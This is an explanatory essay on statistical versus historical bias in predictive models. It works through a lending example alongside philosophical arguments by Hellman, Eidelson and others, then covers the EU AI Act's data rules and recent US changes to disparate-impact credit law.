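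She illustrates this with juvenile records in which 140 of every 1,000 Black juveniles and 40 of every 1,000 white juveniles were rearrested for violence. Suppose that, in both groups, an algorithm wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who are not rearrested and misses 80 per cent of those who are.

| Per 1,000 juveniles | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 96 | 86 |
| Rearrests missed | 32 | 112 |
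| All errors | 128 | 198 |

The error rates are equal, but the algorithm makes about 50 per cent more errors among Black juveniles. If the arrests reflect real violence, most victims of the missed offences will probably be Black too, since most violent crime occurs within racial groups. Equalising error rates can also require different cutoffs for each racial group. A court might have to label a white defendant high-risk at a 15 per cent chance of rearrest but a Black defendant only at 25 per cent, so two people with the same 20 per cent risk would receive different labels.

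Mayson still wants courts to change how they use predictions, by responding to risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible. A group with more high scores would then receive more help. One of her examples is a federal court programme in Philadelphia that helps people leaving prison to find housing, work and treatment. The judges who run it report that 15 per cent of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8 per cent of similar people who did not take part. People who enrol may differ from those who don't, so the support may not explain the whole difference.

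Mayson also limits her argument to tools meant to state a risk. She writes that algorithms for allocating loans, housing or education might have distributional goals, and that not all algorithms should faithfully mirror the past. Her article therefore gives the lender less support than the mirror comparison suggests, but it does suggest another use for the lender's predictions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that research on fairness in machine learning often treats lending as a choice between granting and refusing a loan, when a lender could also offer longer terms and lower interest. If such terms raised repayment among people without savings from 60 to 80 per cent and still covered the lender's costs, the lender could use the same accurate model to find the people who need them.

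### Making an earlier wrong worse

Legal philosopher Deborah Hellman (2020) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that a decision based on accurate data can still wrong someone. She separates injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that changes the facts the data record. Her distinction resembles the one between statistical and historical bias, except that statistical bias also includes innocent mistakes. She expects the second kind of injustice to matter more as data collection improves, because better measurement can't remove it.

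Her argument has four premises:

1. A person has suffered an injustice.
2. A decision-maker treats that injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason for an action.
3. The action deepens or prolongs the harm.
4. The fact that an action would make an earlier injustice worse in this way is a moral reason against it.

The decision-maker therefore has a reason not to act, though other reasons may outweigh it. Hellman's clearest example is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner's abuse has made her more likely to die. The insurer didn't abuse her, but its higher price adds a financial harm to the physical one.

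Hellman also describes a borrower, Darnell, who earns less than he should because employers discriminated against him. His lender worries about relying on income, so it uses credit history, health and marital status instead. But low pay may have damaged his credit and his chances of marrying, and discrimination may have harmed his health. Hellman thinks machine learning might find predictors with weaker links to past injustice, but only if developers direct it to look for them.

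In the example at the start of this section, suppose group B would have had as many savers as group A if the old law had never existed. Then 400 of the 600 people in group B without savings lack them because of the law. Each of the 600 has a two in three chance of being one of those people, but the lender can't tell which ones are. Hellman replies that a decision-maker only needs good evidence that injustice is the cause, and that the reason against acting becomes stronger as the probability of this rises.

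It is harder to say how much this reason should count. Hellman accepts that it may help only applicants who fall just short of the standard, and these applicants are 15 points below the lender's break-even point. Refusing them prolongs the effects of the old law. But 40 per cent of them would default if they got the loan, which could leave them worse off than a refusal, so her principle doesn't clearly favour approving them.

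Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that premise 4 identifies a separate wrong. He attributes some of its appeal to a broader reason not to burden people who are already badly off through no fault of their own. That reason applies equally to the 200 people in group A without savings, some of whom may have lost their savings through illness. Hellman doesn't deny that making misfortune worse may also matter, but she is more confident that compounding injustice does.

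Eidelson attributes the rest of the appeal to what an action expresses. An insurer that treats domestic abuse as one more pricing factor can seem to accept the abuse. A lender that looks at savings doesn't seem to accept past injustice, because savings would help to predict repayment even if no law had ever kept anyone from owning property. He compares such cases to a company that opens a shop wherever there is unmet demand. If a robbery has weakened a local competitor, the new shop makes the effects of the robbery worse, but Eidelson doesn't think it wrongs the competitor. In her reply, Hellman maintains that the wrong is real and suggests that their intuitions may differ.

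*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) contrasts a policing algorithm based on historical crime data with cameras that record offences as they happen, by whether each would still provide good evidence if the injustice were absent. The same test can be used to sort predictors of default. Savings would pass, but membership of group B would fail, since it predicts default only because of the old law. Someone who accepts the test could object to a lender using group membership, or a neighbourhood that reveals it, and still allow one that uses savings.

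### Inequality that follows group lines

Eidelson still has a serious objection to the lender's policy, based on its future effects. Inequality does special damage when it follows race or sex. Employers and lenders start to treat race as a sign of poor skills or bad credit. People who expect rejection then have less reason to invest in skills, which makes the stereotype more accurate. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, each person's losses also reduce the help and contacts available to others in the group.

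A lender that knew exactly who would repay would still approve more people from group A (840) than from group B (720). Eidelson adds that real predictions widen the gap, because good payers from a disadvantaged group more often resemble bad ones. The lender here knows only applicants' savings, so it approves 800 from group A and 400 from group B. Better information could therefore shrink the gap from 40 percentage points to 12, even though the original records contain no errors.

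The two objections apply to different people. Suppose a recent immigrant belongs to group B and has no savings for reasons unrelated to the old law. A lender that refuses her doesn't worsen any injustice the law did to her, so Hellman's argument doesn't apply, but the refusal adds to the pattern that concerns Eidelson. If the lender refuses a man who belongs to no disadvantaged group and whose employer cheated him out of his savings, Hellman's argument applies but Eidelson's doesn't.

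### Fairness measures that accept past labels

Some fairness measures use the recorded outcomes as the standard a model should meet. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, call these "bias preserving", as opposed to "bias transforming" measures, which can require a change from past results. One test is whether a model that reproduces every label exactly would satisfy the measure. Such a model always satisfies equal opportunity, because it identifies all the good payers in both groups, but it fails demographic parity whenever the groups' recorded rates differ, as they do in the lender's files.

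Hedden draws the opposite lesson from the same imaginary model. He thinks a perfect predictor would presumably not be unfair, so its failure to satisfy demographic parity counts against demographic parity. Wachter and colleagues think that because the model satisfies equal opportunity, that measure requires little of a society that is already unequal. They don't consider the status quo neutral, so they think a developer who chooses a measure that preserves it should have to justify that choice. They base this demand on the aims of European equality law, but someone could accept it on moral grounds alone.

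Wachter and colleagues open with the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to assign school-leavers' grades when the pandemic prevented exams in 2020. It adjusted grades to match each school's earlier results, so excellent students at schools with poor results received lower grades than they deserved. Poorer and ethnic minority students suffered most. After a public outcry, the students received higher grades based on their teachers' predictions. Wachter and colleagues observe that this fixed the technical fault without changing the inequalities that had held some schools back.

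The case mixes two problems. A low grade for an excellent student is an error, so a critic could condemn the algorithm without objecting to accurate predictions. The records of schools' past results may have been correct and still reflected unequal access to good teaching. Only the second problem supports the claim that accurate records need justification.

Measures that require change also have drawbacks. To approve 80 per cent of group B, the lender in the example would have to lend to 400 people without savings, of whom 160 would default. In total, 200 of the 800 borrowers from group B would default, compared with 80 of the 800 from group A. The lender could also reach demographic parity by cutting approvals in group A to 40 per cent, but this would help nobody in group B. Neither option would increase anyone's savings. Wachter and colleagues make a strong case that the choice of measure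 needs a reason, but that reason may sometimes favour a measure that preserves existing differences.

### Political choices behind the measures

In *The Myth in the Methodology*, Green and Hu (2018) object to the idea that satisfying any such measure makes a decision fair. They examine the principle that a fair model treats similar people similarly. Two applicants without savings are similar in their finances, but they differ if the law kept one applicant's family from owning property and the other's family gambled its property away. Someone has to decide which of these facts matter before a formula can measure similarity, and Green and Hu argue that this decision belongs in public debate.

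They also worry about what models leave out. A sentencing judge has to weigh preventing further crimes, deterring others, rehabilitating the offender and delivering just punishment. Only the first goal has a measure that suits machine learning, the risk of reoffending. Giving judges a precise score for that risk may lead them to put more weight on preventing further crimes, which changes sentencing policy without a vote. Green and Hu add that using accurate predictions of reoffending can mean punishing Black defendants for having grown up in conditions that promote crime.

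Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, makes a similar complaint about economics. He writes that most definitions of bias treat it as a departure from maximum profit, and so build in the decision-maker's interests. He would instead study how automated decisions affect people's welfare, between groups and within them. In the lending example, the cutoff of 75 per cent comes from the lender's costs and interest rates. A public lender with a budget for losses could set it at 60 per cent and approve all 2,000 applicants without changing any predictions.

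Green and Hu also note that a model trained on old records can't reflect later changes in society. Suppose a public scheme helps people without savings and raises their repayment rate from 60 to 80 per cent. The old files still describe the past correctly, but they now understate how well such people repay. The historical bias has become statistical bias because the data no longer match the present.

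### Is the distinction stable?

Some critics would go further and reject the division between the two kinds of bias. Every label reflects a choice about what to measure, so a developer can often turn historical bias into statistical bias by choosing a different target. The lender's records are correct if it wants to know who will repay, but they contain errors, mainly about group B, if it wants to know who would have repaid with the savings they would have had under just laws. The hospital costs discussed earlier could likewise be an accurate forecast of spending but a poor measure of illness.

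Mitchell and colleagues give examples that support this view. Even a perfect count of crimes would depend on what a society chooses to define as a crime. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. The bankruptcy still happened and may still help predict default, but the rule reflects a judgment about how long it should count against someone.

The objection proves that nobody can classify a fault before stating the target, but not that the classification is arbitrary afterwards. Once the lender has chosen to predict actual repayment, whether its records are correct is a factual question, and in the example they are correct. A different target may also fail to serve the decision. For example, the repayments people would have made in a just world can't cover the lender's actual losses. Hellman's insurer faces the same limit, because women who have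 suffered abuse really are more likely to die, and no better definition of death would remove the difference.

A target based on a just world still has uses. A government deciding who should receive compensation for the old law would want to know how each family would have fared without it. Presenting that estimate as a forecast of who will repay would be a mistake.

Many gaps shrink when developers choose a better target, so they should check the label before concluding that the data reflect real differences. Mayson argues that law and policy should determine what to predict, rather than whichever data are easiest to get. The distinction between statistical and historical bias is most useful for the gaps that remain under every target that fits the purpose of the decision.

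### Facts, values and words

Some of this dispute is about the word "bias". David Danks and Alex John London, in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017), treat bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. Sina Fazelpour and Danks (2021) define algorithmic bias as a systematic deviation in a model's output, performance or impact, relative to some norm. Under these definitions, the lender's model is unbiased relative to a standard of accurate prediction but biased relative to a standard of equal access to credit. Hedden could accept that description, and so could Wachter and colleagues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* similarly covers certain complaints whether they are called matters of "fairness" or "justice".

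The word "bias" can still mislead people about the remedy. A developer who hears that the lender's data are biased may try to clean them, although they contain no errors, and a manager may think there is nothing left to discuss once told that the model is unbiased.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same vocabulary.

| Question about the lender | Kind of question | What would help to answer it |
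|---|---|---|
| How many of the 600 people lack savings because of the old law? | Fact | Research on families' property and wealth over time |
| Would cheaper or longer loans raise repayment? | Fact | A trial with randomly assigned terms |
| Will the government act if the lender does not? | Fact | The political record |
| Does it matter how a person came to be poor? | Value | Moral argument |
| Who should pay for the extra defaults? | Value | Public debate and legislation |

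The question about the government matters because Hedden's preference for leaving a fair model alone depends on someone being able and willing to correct the injustice by other means. If nobody does, Hedden, like Wachter and colleagues, may have reason to change the model, although he would still call it fair.

Who should lose out doesn't depend on whether the lender's records are biased in any sense. If the lender approves the 600 people in group B without savings, it can expect 240 defaults. It could absorb the losses, charge other borrowers more or ask the state for a guarantee. If it refuses them, the 360 who would have repaid lose out.

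## What the law asks of training data and outcomes

The European Union directly regulates the data used to develop some models. American law has no general equivalent and mostly applies to decisions, so whether historical bias is unlawful there depends on whether unintended unequal outcomes count as discrimination.

### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, is the main European rule on training data. It applies to developers of high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. The table summarises the current text. Its last column is an interpretation, because the article does not use the terms statistical or historical bias.

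| Clause | What developers must do | Fault it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Manage the relevant design choices | Any |
| 2(b) | Attend to the data's collection, origin and, for personal data, original purpose | Sampling bias, poor proxies |
| 2(c) | Manage labelling, cleaning, updating and similar work | Measurement error |
| 2(d) | Formulate assumptions about what the data should measure and represent | Poor proxies |
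| 2(e) | Assess whether enough suitable data are available | Underrepresentation |
| 2(f) | Examine possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination | Both biases |
| 2(g) | Take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | Both biases |
| 2(h) | Identify gaps that prevent compliance, and ways to address them | Missing cases or outcomes |
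| 3 | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Statistical bias |
| 4 | Take account of the place and setting in which the system will operate | Sampling bias |

Under paragraph 3, whether data is representative enough depends on the system's intended purpose, so records of approved borrowers may not be representative enough for a system that will assess every applicant. The paragraph covers test data as well as training data, which matters because testing caused the larger errors at Monedo. A lender can't obtain repayment records for applicants it refused, but under clause 2(h) it would still have to identify that gap in the data and consider how to address it.

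The EU AI Act's *Recital 67* extends the quality requirements to labels, which matters if, as in the experiments described earlier, false labels do more harm than underrepresentation. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own. Clause 2(d) covers a different problem, the assumptions about what labels measure. Even if the hospital's cost records had been free of errors, its developers would have had to state and defend the assumption that cost measures illness.

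Clause 2(f) can also cover historical bias, because it isn't limited to inaccurate data. Recital 67 gives the example of biases "inherent in underlying data sets, especially when historical data is being used", and links them to the continuation of existing discrimination. Both texts emphasize feedback loops, like the one between police patrols and crime records.

The law is less clear about what a developer must do after finding historical bias. The lender whose correct records reflect the old law against property ownership could satisfy paragraph 3. Examining its data under clause 2(f) would reveal the gap in approvals between the groups, but other legislation determines whether that gap is unlawful. European equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue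 a legitimate aim. The lender would argue that it needs to know about savings to predict repayment. Article 10 sets no maximum gap and specifies no fairness measure, so a developer could choose one of the "bias preserving" measures that take past outcomes as the standard.

The duties can also conflict. Suresh and Guttag suggest deliberately over-sampling to counter historical bias, but this makes the data less representative, which paragraph 3 seems to discourage. The reference to the system's intended purpose may still allow the practice. Courts have not had to decide, because the article does not apply yet.

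### Later deadlines and wider use of sensitive data

Most high-risk systems were due to come under Article 10 in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

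Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A credit model launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt from Article 10 as long as its design remains much the same. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include welfare fraud models, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The Omnibus also changed who may use sensitive data to look for bias. A lender can't measure a gap between ethnic groups without some information about ethnicity, and European data-protection law restricts the use of such information. Article 10(5) originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus deleted that paragraph and moved the exception to a new Article 4a, which extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. Article 4a doesn't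 oblige this wider group to look for bias.

The exception is narrow. The processing must be strictly necessary, and anyone relying on it must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work;
- limit re-use of the data and protect them, for example by replacing names with codes;
- control and document who has access;
- keep the data from other parties;
- delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
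- record why the processing was necessary.

The European data-protection authorities asked for strict limits in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The deletion rule could make it harder to recheck a system later. Amsterdam's welfare model passed its fairness test after reweighting but then failed in the pilot, so one successful correction may not be enough. The restrictions matter less for comparing men with women or young people with old, because sex and age are not among the special categories of data the exception covers.

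Developers can already use Article 4a, because the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, and the new article is in a part of the Act that already applies. This gives them about 16 months to look for bias before the duties on credit scoring and recruitment begin.

### Treatment and impact in American law

The closest American counterpart to a legal classification of data bias is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (SP 1270), by Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), divides bias into systemic, statistical and human. Systemic bias comes from institutions that favour some groups over others, and includes historical bias. Statistical bias includes unrepresentative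 samples and faults in algorithms. Human bias consists of errors in people's thinking. A model trained on a prejudiced loan officer's decisions could involve all three.

NIST used the same division in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A refused applicant cannot sue on the basis of either document.

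Anti-discrimination law can give an applicant such grounds, through two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. It covers a lender that openly subtracts points for being a woman, and one that chooses a neutral-looking feature in order to exclude women. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. A claim usually has three steps:

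1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes an unequal effect.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would meet that need.

The Supreme Court established the doctrine of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about historical bias. The company used high-school diplomas and general tests to decide who could get its better jobs. In North Carolina, where it operated, 34 per cent of white men and 12 per cent of Black men had finished high school. The diplomas were accurate records, but they reflected generations of unjust, segregated schooling. The Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that the requirements measured ability to do the jobs. The ruling did not depend on an intention to discriminate.

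An accurate model is harder to challenge in court than the diploma requirement in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which had not been shown to predict job performance. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) argues that disparate treatment law seldom fits machine learning in employment, because an employer whose model reproduces past prejudice usually doesn't intend to discriminate. Disparate impact law fits better, but an employer can defend a model by showing that it predicts a legitimate job-related outcome. A model can often pass that test by finding a real pattern, even if the pattern results from earlier discrimination.

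The table applies this reasoning to lending, under laws that recognise both claims.

| Problem | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| The lender uses postcode in order to exclude a group | Covered, if the claimant can prove the motive | Covered |
| The model copies a former officer's prejudiced approvals | Hard to prove | Covered, with a weak defence because approval is not repayment |
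| The records understate one group's repayments | Not covered | Covered, if the claimant can find the error |
| The records are correct but reflect past injustice | Not covered | Possibly covered, but accuracy is a strong defence |

In the example of the old property law, members of group B could show that the lender approves them half as often as members of group A. The lender would reply that savings predict repayment. The claim would then depend on the third step, where group B could propose cheaper or longer loans if these would still cover the lender's costs. If no such alternative existed, the lender would probably win.

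The ban on disparate treatment also limits the remedies. Favier and colleagues found that correcting biased data often amounts to using a different cutoff for each group, and a lender that did this openly by race would be treating applicants differently because of race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. The Court held that fear of a disparate-impact claim could justify discarding the results only if the city had strong evidence that it would lose such a claim.

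### The 2026 change to credit rules

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. From 1977 its implementing rules, Regulation B, recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now administers the rules, removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April with effect from 21 July. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement.

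Neutral criteria now break the Bureau's rules only if someone designed or applied them as proxies, intending to favour or harm a protected group. A lender that picks postcodes to keep out Black applicants is still liable. But if a model learns to use postcode as a proxy for race without anyone intending it, that alone no longer breaks the rules.

The rule also restricts a direct response to historical bias. Lenders may set up special programmes for people who would otherwise not get credit. For-profit lenders could previously reserve these programmes for a particular racial group or for women, but they can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They can still design programmes for people who have little credit history or whose earlier lenders don't report to credit bureaus, which could help people in any group whose credit files contain little information.

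One part of Regulation B still deals with statistical bias. A credit-scoring system that uses age must be statistically sound, and the lender must keep checking that it is, for instance by comparing recent applicants with the population used to validate the system. This requirement concerns predictive accuracy, so a model that accurately reproduces the effects of past injustice can satisfy it.

### The arguments over disparate impact

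The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed. The legal dispute is whether Congress meant the credit law to cover unequal effects. In a 2015 case on the Fair Housing Act, the Supreme Court looked for wording about the consequences of an action and found it in the phrase "otherwise make unavailable". The CFPB argues that the credit law contains no similar wording.

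| Argument that the credit law covers unequal effects | The Bureau's reply |
|---|---|
| Congress prohibited discrimination "on the basis of" race, a phrase the Court had used in *Griggs* | The phrase does not refer to effects, and *Griggs* used it interchangeably with "because of" |
| A Senate report of 1976 said courts could look at effects, and cited *Griggs* | A committee report can't make up for the missing wording in the law |
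| Punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, so some violations must be unintentional | The wording may refer to different degrees of intent |
| The Court applied disparate impact to a section of the Fair Housing Act that has no wording about effects | That section includes an exemption that would be pointless without disparate impact, and the credit law has no such exemption |

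The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, though with little analysis of its text, and two have assumed so without deciding. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes the Bureau's rule as a break with 50 years of consistent authority and links it to an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability. Courts have the final word on what a statute means, so an applicant who is refused credit can still ask one to reject the Bureau's reading.

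The two sides also disagree about the effects on lending. The Bureau fears that lenders worried about liability will consider race when they design their policies or will avoid new methods that would expand credit overall. Some supporters of the change say that lenders already have every incentive to lend to anyone creditworthy. Opponents reply that the Bureau gave no examples of lenders considering race for this reason. They add that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision.

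The Bureau's concern has some basis, as *Ricci* shows, but considering a model's effects doesn't require a lender to use race in individual decisions. The lender could compare approval rates by group and then replace an unreliable feature for everyone. The opponents' point about proof is strongest for statistical bias. If a model undervalues one group because of errors in its records, there may be no discriminatory intent to prove, and correcting the errors would help both the lender and the applicants. For historical bias, removing disparate-impact liability matters most where a lender could meet its needs in a less harmful way, because an accurate model with no such alternative would probably have survived a claim.

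### What remains

The rule faces at least two lawsuits. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts. They are challenging the removal of disparate impact, the limits on special programmes and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second suit.

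The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the credit law against many lenders that are not banks, has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. Berry (2026) reported the change in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision interprets that statute and the Bureau can't overrule it. In *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), Consumer Finance Monitor expects the change to matter most for credit cards, personal loans, most car finance and some small-business loans. State laws that recognise disparate impact also remain in force.

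In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used automated models to assess applicants. According to the attorney general, one model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The state also alleged that Earnest had trained models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions and failed to test them for disparate impact. The settlement required Earnest to improve its oversight and testing of its models. No court ruled on the allegations.

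The two allegations about the models concern different faults. Past discretionary decisions are a poor label for a lender that wants to predict repayment. A college's default rate may be correct and may help predict repayment, but it also reflects how much money students' families had and what jobs graduates could get. Better labels would address the first fault. For the second, the lender would have to show that it needs the college-wide rate to judge an individual applicant, and that nothing less harmful would work.
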